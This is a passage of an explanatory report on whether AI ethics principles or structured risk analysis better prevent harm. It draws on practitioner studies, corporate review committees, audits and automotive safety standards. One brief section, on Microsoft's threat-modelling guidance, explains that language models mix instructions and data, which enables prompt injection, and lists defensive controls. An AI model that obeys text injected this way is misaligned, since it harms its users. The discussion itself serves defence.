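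Finding harms is only half of the disagreement, so the teams should also specify a design. Researchers could run each design on the same simulated week of 10,000 messages, with nurses who can read 500 alerts, and count how many emergencies go unread and which patients sent them. They could also check how many of each team's requirements an outsider can test. Asking each team what share of the harms it thinks it has found would show whether one approach produces more false confidence.

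The amount of work required may explain why nobody has done this. In the STRIDE trial, recall varied between teams with a standard deviation of 0.25. If it varied as much here, researchers would need about 25 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 20 percentage points between two groups. That makes 100 teams and, at 25 hours each, 2,500 hours of work. Language models could produce the lists with far less work, but 100 lists from one model would tend to have the same gaps, and the model's training data might include accounts of the incidents.

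## What practitioners say in interviews and surveys

The experiments leave out deadlines, managers and budgets, which may affect an AI system more than the methods its developers know. Several groups of researchers have asked practitioners how they handle principles and risk analysis at work. These studies are small, with eight to about sixty participants, many of whom were already interested in the subject.

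Rismani and colleagues asked the same people about both approaches, so their study bears most directly on the dispute. Between June and August 2022 they interviewed 30 people at six companies whose jobs involved the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Eleven were researchers, nine were advisers or ethics reviewers, eight were managers and only two were engineers. Most worked for large multinationals and lived in North America. Four of the study's seven authors worked at Google, and the team started recruiting from its own contacts.

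### Principles as a starting point

Some participants treated a breach of their company's public principles as a "jumping off point" for identifying risks. Others started from harm to users or to marginalised groups, and a few from human rights. But the principles were too abstract for them to work out which affected people to prioritise, or how the setting where people use a product creates risks.

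Many participants also saw some value in loose definitions, because a strict one might exclude new harms caused by a new technology. Defenders of principles make a similar argument. People in engineering roles were less comfortable with loose definitions. Some felt unqualified to define the risks and wanted formal guidance. One programme manager described teams that struggled alone with the question "What's fair enough?" and worried about liability if they got it wrong.

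*AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 21 scientists and engineers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, conducted between February and April 2021. Each had received a summary of the Australian government's eight voluntary AI principles and talked mainly about the three or four that mattered most in their work. Reliability and safety came up in 19 interviews, transparency and explainability in 18, and privacy and security in 17. Fairness came up in 10, contestability (people's ability to challenge what a system decides) in 8, and human-centred values in 3. Part of the reason for this pattern is that some of the systems dealt with grass yields or threatened species and made no decisions about individual people.

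The summary defined fairness in one sentence, but interviewees within a single organisation still read it differently. This is the disagreement that Mittelstadt predicted. One interviewee took fairness to mean training on diverse data. Another mentioned removing identifying information, and also wanted the people who bear a system's burdens to get its benefits. A third said that medical researchers may have to exclude some groups to detect a signal, whereas a system for loan applications must treat every population alike.

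Interviewees did make trade-offs between principles. One team chose a model it could explain over an opaque one that performed slightly better. But Lu, Zhu and colleagues analysed the same 21 interviews in *Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (2021) and found little mention of any method for deciding such cases. They also found that teams often left ethical aims out of the requirements or stated them too generally to verify. One interviewee felt good about a project to forecast grass yields because it would help the environment, but that benefit was a project objective that the team did not have to demonstrate.

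These interviews support the critics' complaint about specification, but the same scientists were not doing much better with risk analysis. Lu and colleagues describe the scientists' risk assessments as "done-once-and-forget". Teams would assess a risk such as privacy at one step of development and not return to it, even if the system kept learning from new data. *Towards Implementing Responsible AI* (2022), another paper on these interviews, adds that teams checked ethical risks in isolation, mostly in the data and the models.

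### Problems that teams found and did not fix

Baldassarre, Gigante and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy AI in practice*, asked 34 practitioners about privacy, transparency, security and fairness. Eleven gave interviews and 23 answered the same questions in a written survey. Half said their team had found a problem with one of these principles and not fixed it. Another 12 said their team had fixed such a problem, and 5 said a third party had.

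Twelve people answered a question about what had stopped them from solving the problem. Seven said the solution would have taken too long, and six said it would probably have made the system perform worse. Nobody said the team had no idea how to solve the problem.

That last answer fits poorly with the view of the critics of principles, who think the main difficulty is turning a word such as "fairness" into an engineering decision. These teams had identified a particular problem and a possible remedy, then decided that the remedy cost too much. But a team that never worked out what fairness required of its system would have found no fairness problem to report. The participants also asked for more guidance, including best practices for each stage of development and a reference book that matches problems to solutions. *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering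 for AI* (2025), based on seven interviews and a survey of 51 practitioners, similarly concluded that the ethical issues largely resemble those in other software, but that AI developers lack operational frameworks for handling them.

It is hard to know how serious the unfixed problems were. More than half of Baldassarre and colleagues' participants said that at most 30% of their AI projects go into use, so some of the problems may have been in prototypes that were never used.

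### First reactions to FMEA and STPA

In the second half of each interview, Rismani and colleagues used a car tyre as an example to introduce FMEA and a new surgical technique to introduce STPA. They spent about five minutes explaining each method and ten discussing it. The participants had no expertise in safety engineering, so their answers are first impressions.

Those impressions were mostly good. Participants strongly agreed that the methods would give their work a structure it lacked, and a few recognised FMEA's steps from exercises they already ran. Many liked that an STPA team begins with the people affected, what they value and what they could lose, because the company principles had helped them least with this. But within minutes, ethicists and social scientists in the group raised the best objection made by defenders of principles, which is that the team would need guidance on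 values to complete that first step.

Participants also doubted whether the methods could cover a language model or an image generator that has no defined use, or has hundreds. A team can list the functions of the hospital chatbot, but the makers of the language model behind it would have to list everything anyone might ask the model to do. One researcher said that in large models the boundaries between functions "are not there anymore".

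Practitioners could easily name some failures, such as a chatbot that responds worse to people from poorer postcodes, but they doubted they could name them all. They also worried about scoring. One researcher said that with some risks you can't tell whether the likelihood is 10% or 90%, which would make FMEA's occurrence score a guess. Others thought that STPA's diagrams of commands and feedback would oversimplify social relationships, and that an FMEA team could fill in its table without considering the social setting.

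A product manager's biggest reaction was that both methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at". Companies would have to hire a new type of person and change what they reward. Participants were interested in STPA only if someone could show them evidence that it worked.

The comparison with principles is uneven because these practitioners had worked with their companies' principles for a year or more and knew the frustrations, whereas they met FMEA and STPA as a neat sequence of steps and didn't have to fill in a 200-row table. Rismani and colleagues themselves think the methods are necessary but not sufficient. A team could use them to make software that classifies people by gender slightly safer, but not to decide whether anyone should automate that classification.

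### People who already analyse hazards and threats

People with more experience of risk analysis describe a less orderly process. For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) approached 37 people, mostly through personal connections, and held half-hour interviews with eight: four in industry, three consultants and a university instructor. They suspect the topic put people off because admitting knowledge of a risk can create legal liability. Two participants asked to see the questions in advance.

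Only one of the eight participants described a formal hazard analysis process that the company tracked. Teams kept their records in spreadsheets, which made it hard to connect a hazard with later changes to the system. One participant tried a new method they had developed at a company, which appreciated the thinking but found the method too complicated for its schedule. A consultant's client had trouble training staff in STPA. The instructor taught students to use fault trees to trace failures back to their causes, but saw no sign that they did so afterwards. Another consultant complained that some organisations analyse hazards mainly to placate newer employees, which seems very similar to ethics washing.

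Threat analysis appears better established in conventional software security. *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 13 security specialists at seven large organisations in sectors such as energy, finance and transport. The interviews took place between August 2022 and February 2023 and covered ordinary software and infrastructure, not AI in particular. STRIDE was the most common method, partly because it is easy to explain. Teams used its six categories as loose prompts, often without working through every element of the system diagram.

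Participants valued the sessions for the threats they found, and almost as much for teaching developers to think about security. They said that in one case an analysis during procurement later prevented a ransomware attack. But the teams often had no up-to-date description of the system to analyse, and the security staff were busy with a backlog of applications already in use. Whether anyone acted on the results depended on the team and on the product owner, who decides what the team works on next. Most teams analysed a system once and seldom revised the analysis.

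One specialist who runs the sessions had noticed that worked examples in training could backfire, because teams then found only the threats in the examples. This is the objection about known threats. At that point, the specialist said, "you can also just give them a checklist". Another specialist thought that teams could learn to do nearly all of the analysis themselves but would still need a security expert to find the last 5%.

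Most of the Dutch participants opposed making threat analysis compulsory because they thought developers would then tick boxes and write less down. Martelaro and colleagues' interviewees reported formal processes mainly in regulated industries, where teams have to comply with standards. The two accounts are compatible, since a rule can make a company carry out an analysis without making its staff do it well. If a company relies on enthusiasm instead, it will get good analyses only from enthusiastic teams.

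Most of the participants in Verreydt and colleagues' study were advocates of threat analysis. The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre sponsored the study and supplied the first contacts, and none of the organisations had tried threat analysis and given it up. Even so, one participant called its effectiveness "an article of faith". Interviewees can report that their colleagues now talk more about security, but they cannot know how many threats a session missed, and neither could the students in the STRIDE trial.

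### Tools for putting principles into practice

Practitioners who ask for help with principles already have many tools to choose from. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) examined the OECD's catalogue, which contained 938 tools on 17 July 2025. The tools range from software libraries to checklists and training courses. Transparency is the most common aim, followed by fairness and robustness. Few tools address explainability, digital security or environmental sustainability, and training materials are the rarest type.

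Transparency differs from explainability, because a company can publish a great deal about a system without helping anyone understand a particular decision. Papademas and colleagues suggest that developers have built tools for whatever is easiest to measure or most in demand. Demand can't be the whole explanation, because Baldassarre and colleagues' participants rated a tool that explains a model after it is built as the most useful for preventing problems. Such tools exist, but some practitioners may not know about them.

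Papademas and colleagues may have found few security tools partly because of where they looked, since security specialists keep their own catalogues. The researchers also used the OECD's labels without checking them, and a count of tools does not show how many people use them or whether they work.

Twenty-four of the entries are trust or quality marks, schemes that certify AI systems against a set of criteria. They mostly cover testing and operation, and much less often planning, design or data collection. A hospital that relied on such a mark might not discover until final testing, when a redesign would be expensive, that its nurses could not read all the alerts. Papademas and colleagues did not break down the other 914 tools by stage, so their evidence of a gap in early design is limited to the marks. The gap came later for the practitioners in Baldassarre and colleagues' study, who mostly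 dealt with the principles during design and development but, for addressing problems, most wanted a tool for monitoring a system after release.

### How many companies report principles and assessments

The largest set of figures comes from Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), which covers 2,972 companies. Of these, 43.7% publicly describe an AI strategy, 13% say the strategy follows a formal governance framework, and 72% report no impact assessment of their AI. Ten investment firms support the project.

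A language model produced most of these answers by reading the companies' public documents, and it recorded a practice only if a document stated it explicitly. Analysts checked at least a tenth of the sample, and companies could correct their entries. A company that analyses hazards but never publishes the results could therefore be among the 72%. The data cannot establish the claim in a Thomson Reuters article that 72% of companies "conduct no AI impact assessments".

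The 72% of companies with no public assessment include many that publish nothing about an AI strategy. Since 28% do report an assessment, at least 16% of all companies have a public strategy but no public assessment. That gap is considerable, though much smaller than 72%. The sample favours large companies and sectors where AI poses more risk to workers, so results for smaller firms may be quite different.

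In *New data reveals AI governance gap between policy and practice*, Fowler (2026) reports on an earlier analysis of 1,000 companies from the same project. In that sample, 48% had an AI strategy or guidelines, and 71% of those, or about 34% of all the companies, included principles such as ethical or trustworthy AI. Of the companies with a strategy, 68% did not adequately assess its wider effects on society, so about 15% of the full sample had a strategy and assessed those effects adequately. Fowler, who works for the foundation, doesn't explain what counts as adequate.

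PwC Ireland's *Responsible AI practices are still in their infancy in Ireland* reports that 33% of Irish survey respondents and 47% of American ones applied a risk-based approach to AI governance. Difficulty in scaling principles into operations was a key barrier for 77% of the Irish respondents and 50% of the Americans. PwC is a consultancy that sells advice on such matters. "Risk-based" could mean anything from a full STPA to a manager's rough sorting of projects into high and low risk. "Impact assessment" in the larger study is similarly broad, so these figures can't show how many companies use structured risk analysis.

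### Obstacles that both approaches share

If a company replaced its principles with STPA, its staff would spend less time arguing about what "fairness" means in general, but they would have to keep a model of the system up to date, learn an unfamiliar method and define the uses they were analysing. That work is specific to risk analysis. Many of the complaints in the interviews would remain whichever approach the company chose.

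Time is the most obvious constraint. Rismani and colleagues' participants described having a month to build a dataset for testing a product, and fixes that could take years. Verreydt and colleagues' security teams had too few people to support every development team. Both approaches also depend on outsiders who know things the developers don't, and who take time to find and brief. One of Rismani and colleagues' participants feared that the team was applying an American view to products for the whole world. In Martelaro and colleagues' interviews, one team usually left its designer out of discussions about hazards "because he doesn't have AI in his title".

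Incentives work against both approaches too. Companies reward product teams for launches, and a researcher told Rismani and colleagues that these teams will call an assessment "nice" and then point out that nobody measures their performance that way. Martelaro and colleagues report that some companies discouraged staff from looking for hazards because a written record could make the company culpable later. One employer had instead paid a bonus to employees who reported a possible failure that later occurred, but an employee whose warning led the company to remove the hazard in time would apparently get nothing.

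Participants in Rismani and colleagues' study said that the people who assess a system may lack the power to act on what they find, and that it was often unclear who was responsible for a component that several teams shared. Four of the six companies in the study had formal ethics reviews, but where a review is optional, a team in a hurry can skip it. A reviewer at the hospital could use either a principle or a hazard table to show that the nurses will read only a third of the chatbot's alerts, and the managers could still launch the chatbot on schedule.

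## Organisations that started from principles

Practitioners told Rismani and colleagues that the people who review AI products often lack the power to stop a launch. Google set up committees with this power, which judged projects by principles the company had published in 2018. Google later rewrote those principles. Its history shows that a list of values can change a company's decisions, but also that the company can easily revise the list.

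### Google's principles and its review committees

Google set seven objectives for its AI applications. They should be socially beneficial, avoid unfair bias, be safe, be accountable to people, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards, and be available for uses that accord with these principles. The company called the seven "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". It also listed four kinds of application that it would not design or deploy:

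- technologies likely to cause overall harm;
- weapons and other technologies whose principal purpose is to injure people;
- surveillance that breaks accepted international norms;
- technologies meant for purposes that conflict with international law or human rights.

Only the weapons ban comes close to being a rule an outsider could check. Under the first item, Google could still proceed if the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, which makes it a rule for weighing projects rather than refusing them. The surveillance item depends on which norms count as accepted. Even the weapons ban leaves room for argument, because software that identifies vehicles in aerial photographs could help a traffic planner or a bomber crew. Google also said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' health care, and search and rescue.

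The committees did turn down business. In September 2020 a financial firm wanted Google's cloud unit to build AI to help it decide whom to lend to, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal (2021). The unit thought AI credit scoring could become a market worth billions of dollars a year. In October its review committee, nicknamed Lemonaid and made up of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers, voted unanimously against the project. The members reasoned that the system would have to learn from past data and might repeat past discrimination against people of colour and other marginalised groups. They had rejected three similar proposals in the previous year, and now adopted a policy of declining every deal related to creditworthiness until researchers had made more progress on bias.

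Other Google committees restricted software that reads emotions. A company-wide council held back new services of this kind, partly because the same facial expression can go with different feelings in different cultures. A second cloud committee blocked 13 planned emotions, including embarrassment and contentment, from a photo-labelling tool. Fortune (2022) reported that Google Cloud also declined to build a system to judge callers' stress from their breathing and tone of voice, because it risked racial or ethnic bias.

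These refusals count against the claim that vague principles have no effect. "Avoid unfair bias" helped keep Google out of a market it wanted to enter, although the company never defined fairness. But the committee also needed an account of how a system trained on old data could reproduce past discrimination, which an STPA team would call a loss scenario.

The principle was also easier to apply because the committee could say no. Google declined to build a lending system, so it did not have to decide which measure of fairness such a system should meet. A committee like this would be less help to the managers of the hospital chatbot, because they have already decided to have one.

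Most of what is known about these votes comes from the people who ran the committees. It is reasonable to believe them about what they refused, because they gave dates, vote counts and reasons that their colleagues could have contradicted. But they also chose which decisions to describe, and had little reason to mention a harmful project they had approved. Without the number of approvals, outsiders can't tell how strict the committees were. The insiders also can't show that Google would have taken the lending project if it had no principles, since its lawyers might have objected.

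A separate team, Responsible Innovation, checked Google's internal projects against the principles. It did more than 500 reviews in one year, including one of the Bard chatbot, according to OODA Loop's summary of a Wired article. The team then lost its leader, and Google began to restructure it. Google said the work would continue in a stronger form but declined to give details. The number of reviews shows that a large company can routinely check its products against principles, but it doesn't show how many products changed as a result.

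### Google's revision of 2025

By April 2024 Google had added the warning "this list may evolve" to its list of banned applications. On 4 February 2025 it removed the list. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported the change the next day.

Google replaced the seven objectives with three "core tenets": bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. It announced them in *Responsible AI*, a blog post that does not mention the deleted list. The company explained that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that governments and standards bodies now had their own frameworks. It also argued that democracies should lead in the global competition over AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

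| What Google ruled out in 2018 | What it wrote in the 2025 announcement |
|---|---|
| Technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweigh the risks | It will assess whether the benefits substantially outweigh the risks |
| Weapons | No specific commitment |
| Surveillance that violates accepted norms | No specific commitment |
| Technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights | Its work will stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights |

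The two general items survived in a softer form, while the two that named a kind of product were dropped. This suggests a problem for critics who want more specific principles. A company can keep a promise to "be socially beneficial" indefinitely, because nobody can prove that it has broken it, but a company that promises not to build weapons may lose contracts, which gives it a reason to withdraw the promise. The European expert group's red lines met similar resistance from industry and were dropped before publication.

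If an organisation can rewrite its own principles, they constrain it only about as much as it fears being seen to change them. That fear may have had some effect on Google, because its list of banned uses lasted more than six years and the removal made the news within a day. A company can delete a row from an internal hazard table without any publicity. But Google needed no outsider's consent to drop its promise. It could have bound itself more tightly by writing the ban into contracts that others could enforce.

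On 1 May 2026 the US Department of War named Google as one of eight companies with agreements on the use of AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). In October 2026, Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026) reported that the research engineer Sofia Liguori had left over the company's military contracts.

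The old list might not have prevented the agreement, because Google had always allowed itself some military work, but it would have given objectors a better argument. They could have asked Google to show that the ban on weapons did not cover the work. Under the new text, they have to argue that the risks outweigh the benefits or that the work conflicts with international law, and both are hard to prove from outside the company.

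Google still uses principles in its reviews. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes expert reviews before each AI launch, "guided by our AI Principles", and a forum at Google DeepMind that approves new models. But for its most specific tests, Google has come to rely on a form of risk analysis, set out in a separate document called the Frontier Safety Framework. Google tested its Gemini 3 model against the framework's thresholds, which mark the point where a model's abilities in areas such as cyberattacks could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards.

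### An audit that lists ways of failing a principle

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), most of them at Google, had already proposed a way to join the two approaches. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* sets out a five-stage audit that a company's own staff carry out before a product's launch.

1. **Scoping.** The auditors confirm which principles the product should meet, review its intended use, and assess whom it could affect and how badly.
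2. **Mapping.** They find out who is responsible for each part of the product, interview the developers and begin an FMEA.
3. **Artifact collection.** They gather documents, such as a record of where the data came from and a "model card" that describes how the model performs for different groups of people. If a document is missing, they can require the product team to write it.
4. **Testing.** They try to make the system fail in the ways listed in the FMEA, giving priority to the greatest risks, and then update the FMEA with what they find.
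5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the principles and draw up a plan with the engineers to reduce the remaining risks. Management can then launch the product, delay it or abandon it.

These auditors look for ways the product could fail to meet a stated principle, whereas an engineer doing an ordinary FMEA looks for ways a function could fail. Software that works exactly as its designers intended can therefore still appear in the auditors' table. Raji and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary consultancy that has five principles and two clients. One client wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles, and the other wants software that screens reports of possible child abuse.

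| Principle | A way of failing it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | The booth ignores autistic customers, or people from cultures with different habits of smiling | Test it with images chosen to confuse the model, then retrain it on more varied faces |
| Privacy | The booth processes customers' faces without their agreement | Ask customers to opt in, and explain how the company stores the data |
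| Safety | The screening software raises a false alarm, and a family is separated | Test it on profiles of many kinds of people, and consider cancelling the project |
| Safety | The screening software misses a child who is in danger | The same |

The auditors rate each risk as high, middle or low according to its likelihood and severity. They base likelihood partly on how often the failure occurred in their tests, which is more reliable than guessing in a meeting. They also avoid the doubtful multiplication of scores used in the risk priority number. But they don't score detection separately, so a failure that staff would notice at once can get the same rating as one that nobody would notice.

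This method answers an objection from ethicists whom Rismani and colleagues introduced to FMEA and STPA. The ethicists said that a team needs some source of values before it can list losses. Here the company's principles are that source, and the FMEA turns each principle into failures that a tester can try to provoke. If the hospital had used the method, its principle of fairness would have led to a test of how the chatbot handles messages in a second language.

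A threshold still has to come from somewhere else. Raji and colleagues ask how similar a system's performance must be across groups to be acceptable, and suggest that people could develop standards like those in safety engineering. They add that the choice between more false alarms and more missed cases depends on the organisation's values, so the hospital's managers would still have to choose their 95% threshold.

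Both clients are invented, so the paper shows what an audit would contain but not whether it would find more problems than another method. Raji and colleagues knew of no earlier use of FMEA to examine ethical risks in a large commercial AI product.

Internal auditors can examine training data and unfinished models, while outsiders can often only query the finished system. But internal auditors also "share an organizational interest with the target of the audit", as Raji and colleagues acknowledge. About a year after they presented the paper, Google reorganised its responsible AI teams following the acrimonious departure of Timnit Gebru, one of the co-authors, according to Fortune (2021). A company that employs the auditors and can reorganise their team can weaken an audit without changing the procedure, though this reorganisation is not evidence that anyone suppressed one.

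### Microsoft's voice software and its product teams

Microsoft has also used principles to set conditions on a product it later sold. Its engineers had developed software that could imitate a person's voice from a short sample. The software could help people with impaired speech, but it could also help someone fake a recording of a politician. Microsoft's Sensitive Uses panel, which included specialists in human rights, data science and engineering, debated it for more than two years, according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal. The company released it in full in February 2021, on conditions that included verifying the consent of the person whose voice the software copies. Staff trained in the company's policy also had to approve purchases.

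The panel had worked out what the principles required in practice, which Google's lending committee had put off doing. For example, an auditor can check whether a speaker consented. But a company cannot spend two years of specialists' time on every product, so most product teams have to work from general rules. Microsoft has an internal standard that turns its principles into requirements for these teams.

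Even so, some teams struggled to apply the principles. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Layoffs in Responsible AI Teams* quotes a laid-off Microsoft employee, who told The Verge that people would look at the principles from the company's office of responsible AI and respond, "I don't know how this applies". A former employee may exaggerate how much colleagues needed help, and a single remark can't show how common the problem was, but this one matches the complaints of practitioners at other organisations.

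The blog's explanation is that developers work from bug reports and tickets, which describe tasks that somebody can finish. Specialists in ethics often ask them to stop and reflect, which is hard to turn into a ticket. In threat modelling, a team must ask what can go wrong and then what it will do about it. The blog promotes threat modelling, so its recommendation is predictable, but Microsoft's voice software supports it, because "verify the speaker's consent" is a task that a developer can build a product around.

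A review can also lead to a simpler solution than AI. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a client asked IBM to adapt its face recognition software to detect fevers and face coverings. IBM's ethics board declined because manual checks would be enough and intrude less on privacy. A team that starts with a table of the software's possible failures might never ask whether the client needs the software.

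### Defence principles and the proposal for an ethics board

Military organisations have published principles too, but have had more trouble putting them into practice. The US Department of Defense wants its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Its implementation plan assigns tasks to particular offices, with estimated dates. The department's Defense Innovation Unit has worksheets with questions such as whether the team has clearly defined its tasks. Blanchard and colleagues object that the plan has no method for resolving conflicts between principles, and that the worksheets have no criteria for a good answer. Difficult moral decisions therefore fall to researchers, developers and operators who may know little about ethics.

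Australia's defence scientists proposed something closer to a hazard table. Each row lists an ethical issue, the planned actions, a timeline and the person responsible. But the team must estimate the risk that leaving the issue unaddressed poses to the project's objectives. A surveillance project could achieve all its objectives while violating the privacy of thousands of people, so a team that followed this instruction literally could give a serious harm a low rating.

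*From AI Ethics Principles to Practices* (Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas, 2024) proposes that an independent ethics board should interpret the principles. The board would include experts on AI, law and military ethics, and representatives of the defence institution, technology companies and civil society. Its members would try to agree on rules whose effects everyone involved could accept as fair.

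First, they divide a system's life into stages, from procurement to retirement, and identify the ethical risks at each stage and who is accountable for them. Next, they interpret each principle by its purpose, as judges sometimes do with a constitution, and derive requirements from it. Taddeo and colleagues reject a literal reading, because it can defeat the purpose; a historical reading, because no elected legislature wrote the principles; and comparison with other courts' rulings, because AI ethics has no such tradition. Finally, the board decides which principle takes precedence under which conditions. For instance, if a supplier won't explain how its system works, the board might be flexible about software for military logistics and strict about software for attacks, where a mistake would do far more damage.

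Taddeo and colleagues try this on a principle of the UK Ministry of Defence, "human-centricity", under which officials must consider a system's effects on military staff, civilians and targets. Before a project could move beyond procurement, the board might require four things:

- an analysis of the ethical risks, with an effective plan to reduce them;
- a cost-benefit analysis that shows any breach of rights to be proportionate;
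- evidence that the system is more sustainable than the alternatives;
- evidence that the supplier keeps traceable records and has no history of withholding necessary information.

These requirements are much easier to check than "human-centricity", although people could still disagree about what is proportionate. The first requirement is itself a risk analysis, so a board that began with principles would end up asking for one.

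Taddeo and colleagues call the requirements "purely hypothetical" because no board of this kind produced them. The Ministry of Defence sponsored the research, and Taddeo belongs to the ministry's ethics advisory board, so the method comes from people who know the ministry well. The paper does not report that the ministry used the method or that any weapon or computer system changed because of it.

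### Two Swedish pilots

Felländer, Rebane and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving a Data-driven Risk Assessment Methodology for Ethical AI*, did test their method, DRESS-eAI, on two real projects. They modelled its six phases on an international standard for risk management:

1. describe the system and the values or policies that apply to it;
2. survey the organisation's weaknesses;
3. identify and rank risk scenarios;
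4. choose ways to reduce the risks, and give each risk an owner;
5. consult the people affected;
6. review the results and repeat the survey.

The survey has more than 150 questions, which the method's developers divide among technical, legal, business and other staff. Staff answer yes, in progress, not sure or no. One question asks whether the team has compared error rates between groups, and another whether the organisation could shut down a malfunctioning system before it harms anyone. The assessors then match the answers to the organisation's own principles. If a company promises fairness and its technical staff answer "no" to the question about error rates, the results show the gap.

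In the first pilot, a model used 64 pieces of information about each job seeker to predict how far that person was from the labour market. The system then placed the person in one of three categories, though a caseworker could sometimes change the placement. The assessors found nine scenarios that were both likely and severe. The organisation changed the caseworkers' screens to prevent misuse of the results, wrote statements of the system's purpose and added explanations of its predictions. It also set up a permanent ethics group. Felländer and colleagues report that the system could then be used more widely.

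The second project was still only an idea for software that would select transactions on online marketplaces for review as possible tax fraud. The assessors mostly found gaps in the organisation. For example, it had no strategy for ethical risks and nobody accountable for them. A year later the organisation had a policy and planned to create a steering committee.

The first pilot is the better evidence because the assessment led to changes in a working product. Even in that pilot, the most obvious danger, discrimination against groups such as foreign-born women, had come up early as a concern. Felländer and colleagues do not list the nine scenarios or report whether the model made fewer mistakes about these women after the changes. A new ethics group and policy show that managers took the exercise seriously, but job seekers and taxpayers may be no better off.

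Felländer and colleagues evaluated a method they had developed themselves, and they concede that surveys of this kind can wrongly confirm their own effectiveness. They did report some faults, including a question that asked whether the team had an automated process for checking its data. The question was meant to reveal that no human was overseeing the checks, but the staff who answered it misunderstood it, so the developers rewrote it to ask about an automated process with human oversight. An insider can report this kind of detail, which an outsider who saw only the completed survey would probably have missed. To find out whether the method reduces harm, someone independent would have to compare the system's decisions before and after the assessment.

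## Organisations that started from risk analysis

Several organisations that started from principles ended up asking for a risk analysis. Companies that start from risk analysis have to decide what they want to protect before they can list what might go wrong, and their lists of what to protect can look a lot like principles.

### Microsoft's threat modelling for AI systems

Microsoft developed STRIDE for software that handles the same input the same way every time and treats whatever a user types as data. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* explains why neither assumption holds for generative AI. A language model may give different answers to the same message. It reads instructions and data as one stream of text, which makes prompt injection possible. If the model can also operate other software and keep a memory, one mistake can set off a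 chain of further actions.

The guidance has roughly six steps:

1. List what needs protection. This includes users' safety, their trust in the system, their privacy and the integrity of the system's instructions.
2. Describe the system as it really runs, including which outside sources it reads, which tools it can use and where a human must approve an action.
3. Ask who might misuse the system, and how honest users could come to harm by relying on it too much or using it for something else.
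4. Rank the threats by severity, and use likelihood to choose the kind of response.
5. Build controls into the design, such as narrow permissions and human approval for irreversible actions.
6. Keep logs, plan how to respond to failures, and repeat the analysis as the system changes.

Safety, trust and privacy would fit easily into a set of AI principles. Microsoft also wants teams to set "never do" boundaries, because some risks are unacceptable whatever the benefit. The hospital might decide that its chatbot must never tell someone with chest pain to wait. These boundaries resemble the red lines that the European expert group dropped, but Microsoft lets each team choose its own.

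The fourth step ranks harms by severity alone, instead of the usual practice of multiplying severity by likelihood. Microsoft argues that multiplication gives false comfort in a very large system, where a failure that occurs once in a million interactions could occur thousands of times a day. The hospital's chatbot handles 10,000 messages a week, so it would fail in this way about once in two years. A service with 3 billion messages a day would do so 3,000 times daily. But a team could still multiply and avoid the false comfort if it counted failures per day instead of per message. A team with little time that ranks by severity alone might also spend all of it on catastrophes that almost never happen and neglect a moderate harm that thousands of people suffer every day.

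Microsoft opens by conceding that it "cannot anticipate every misuse or emergent behavior", which is the main objection that defenders of principles raise against threat analysis. Its answer is to limit the damage from unforeseen attacks. If the chatbot can open only the record of the patient who is writing, an attacker with a new method gets one record instead of the whole database.

Microsoft contrasts this with traditional threat modelling, which it says assumes that a team can remove every risk. That seems unfair to the older methods, since safety engineers have long planned for residual risk. The company also doesn't name a product it changed because of the new guidance, or compare the threats teams find using the guidance with those they find using ordinary STRIDE.

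### From a hazard to a safety case in cars

Under ISO 21448, the standard for cars that cause harm without malfunctioning, a car maker must not only limit the damage but also show that the remaining risk is acceptable. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at the chip company Qualcomm approach this. Their example is a feature that steers the car on divided highways while the driver's hands are off the wheel. The driver is still responsible, but the developer of a driverless car would have to answer the same questions.

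The hazard is that the car's vision software wrongly judges a road to be suitable, and the driver lets go of the wheel when the car needs steering by hand. The engineers first rated this hazard under the older standard for faults, ISO 26262, which combines three scores:

- severity: how badly people could be hurt;
- exposure: how often the situation arises;
- controllability: how easily the driver could prevent the harm.

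The combination gives a safety level from A to D, or the lowest rating, "quality management", which means that ordinary quality control is enough. This hazard was rated quality management because the driver remains in charge. Some engineers think that rating means a component does not affect safety, and Abbaspour and colleagues wrote the paper to correct them.

When the engineers analysed the same hazard under ISO 21448, they again found that it could injure someone severely and that drivers could normally, but not always, prevent the harm. Under this standard, that is enough to require a closer look. The engineers drew a tree of possible causes and traced the hazard to a possible flaw in what the vision software had learned from its training data. They then compared the remaining risk with an acceptance criterion, such as being at least as safe as a competent human driver, and assumed for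 the sake of the example that the risk was too high. The analysis led to a new requirement that the car use several kinds of sensing to confirm it is on a suitable road.

An acceptance criterion is too general to test directly, so the engineers divide it into targets for particular kinds of scenario. Suppose, with invented figures, that the feature is allowed to cause at most one injury in 100 million kilometres by switching on wrongly, and that one wrong activation in 1,000 injures someone. The feature is then allowed one wrong activation in 100,000 kilometres. If the team assigns half of that allowance to roadworks, the limit there is one wrong activation in 200,000 kilometres. If cars meet roadworks every 100 kilometres, this equals one wrong activation per 2,000 roadworks. By the earlier formula for test distance, the car must pass about 6,000 roadworks without a wrong activation to show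 with 95% confidence that it meets this target. The team can stage many of these on a track or in simulation, which is much quicker than driving 600,000 kilometres to find them.

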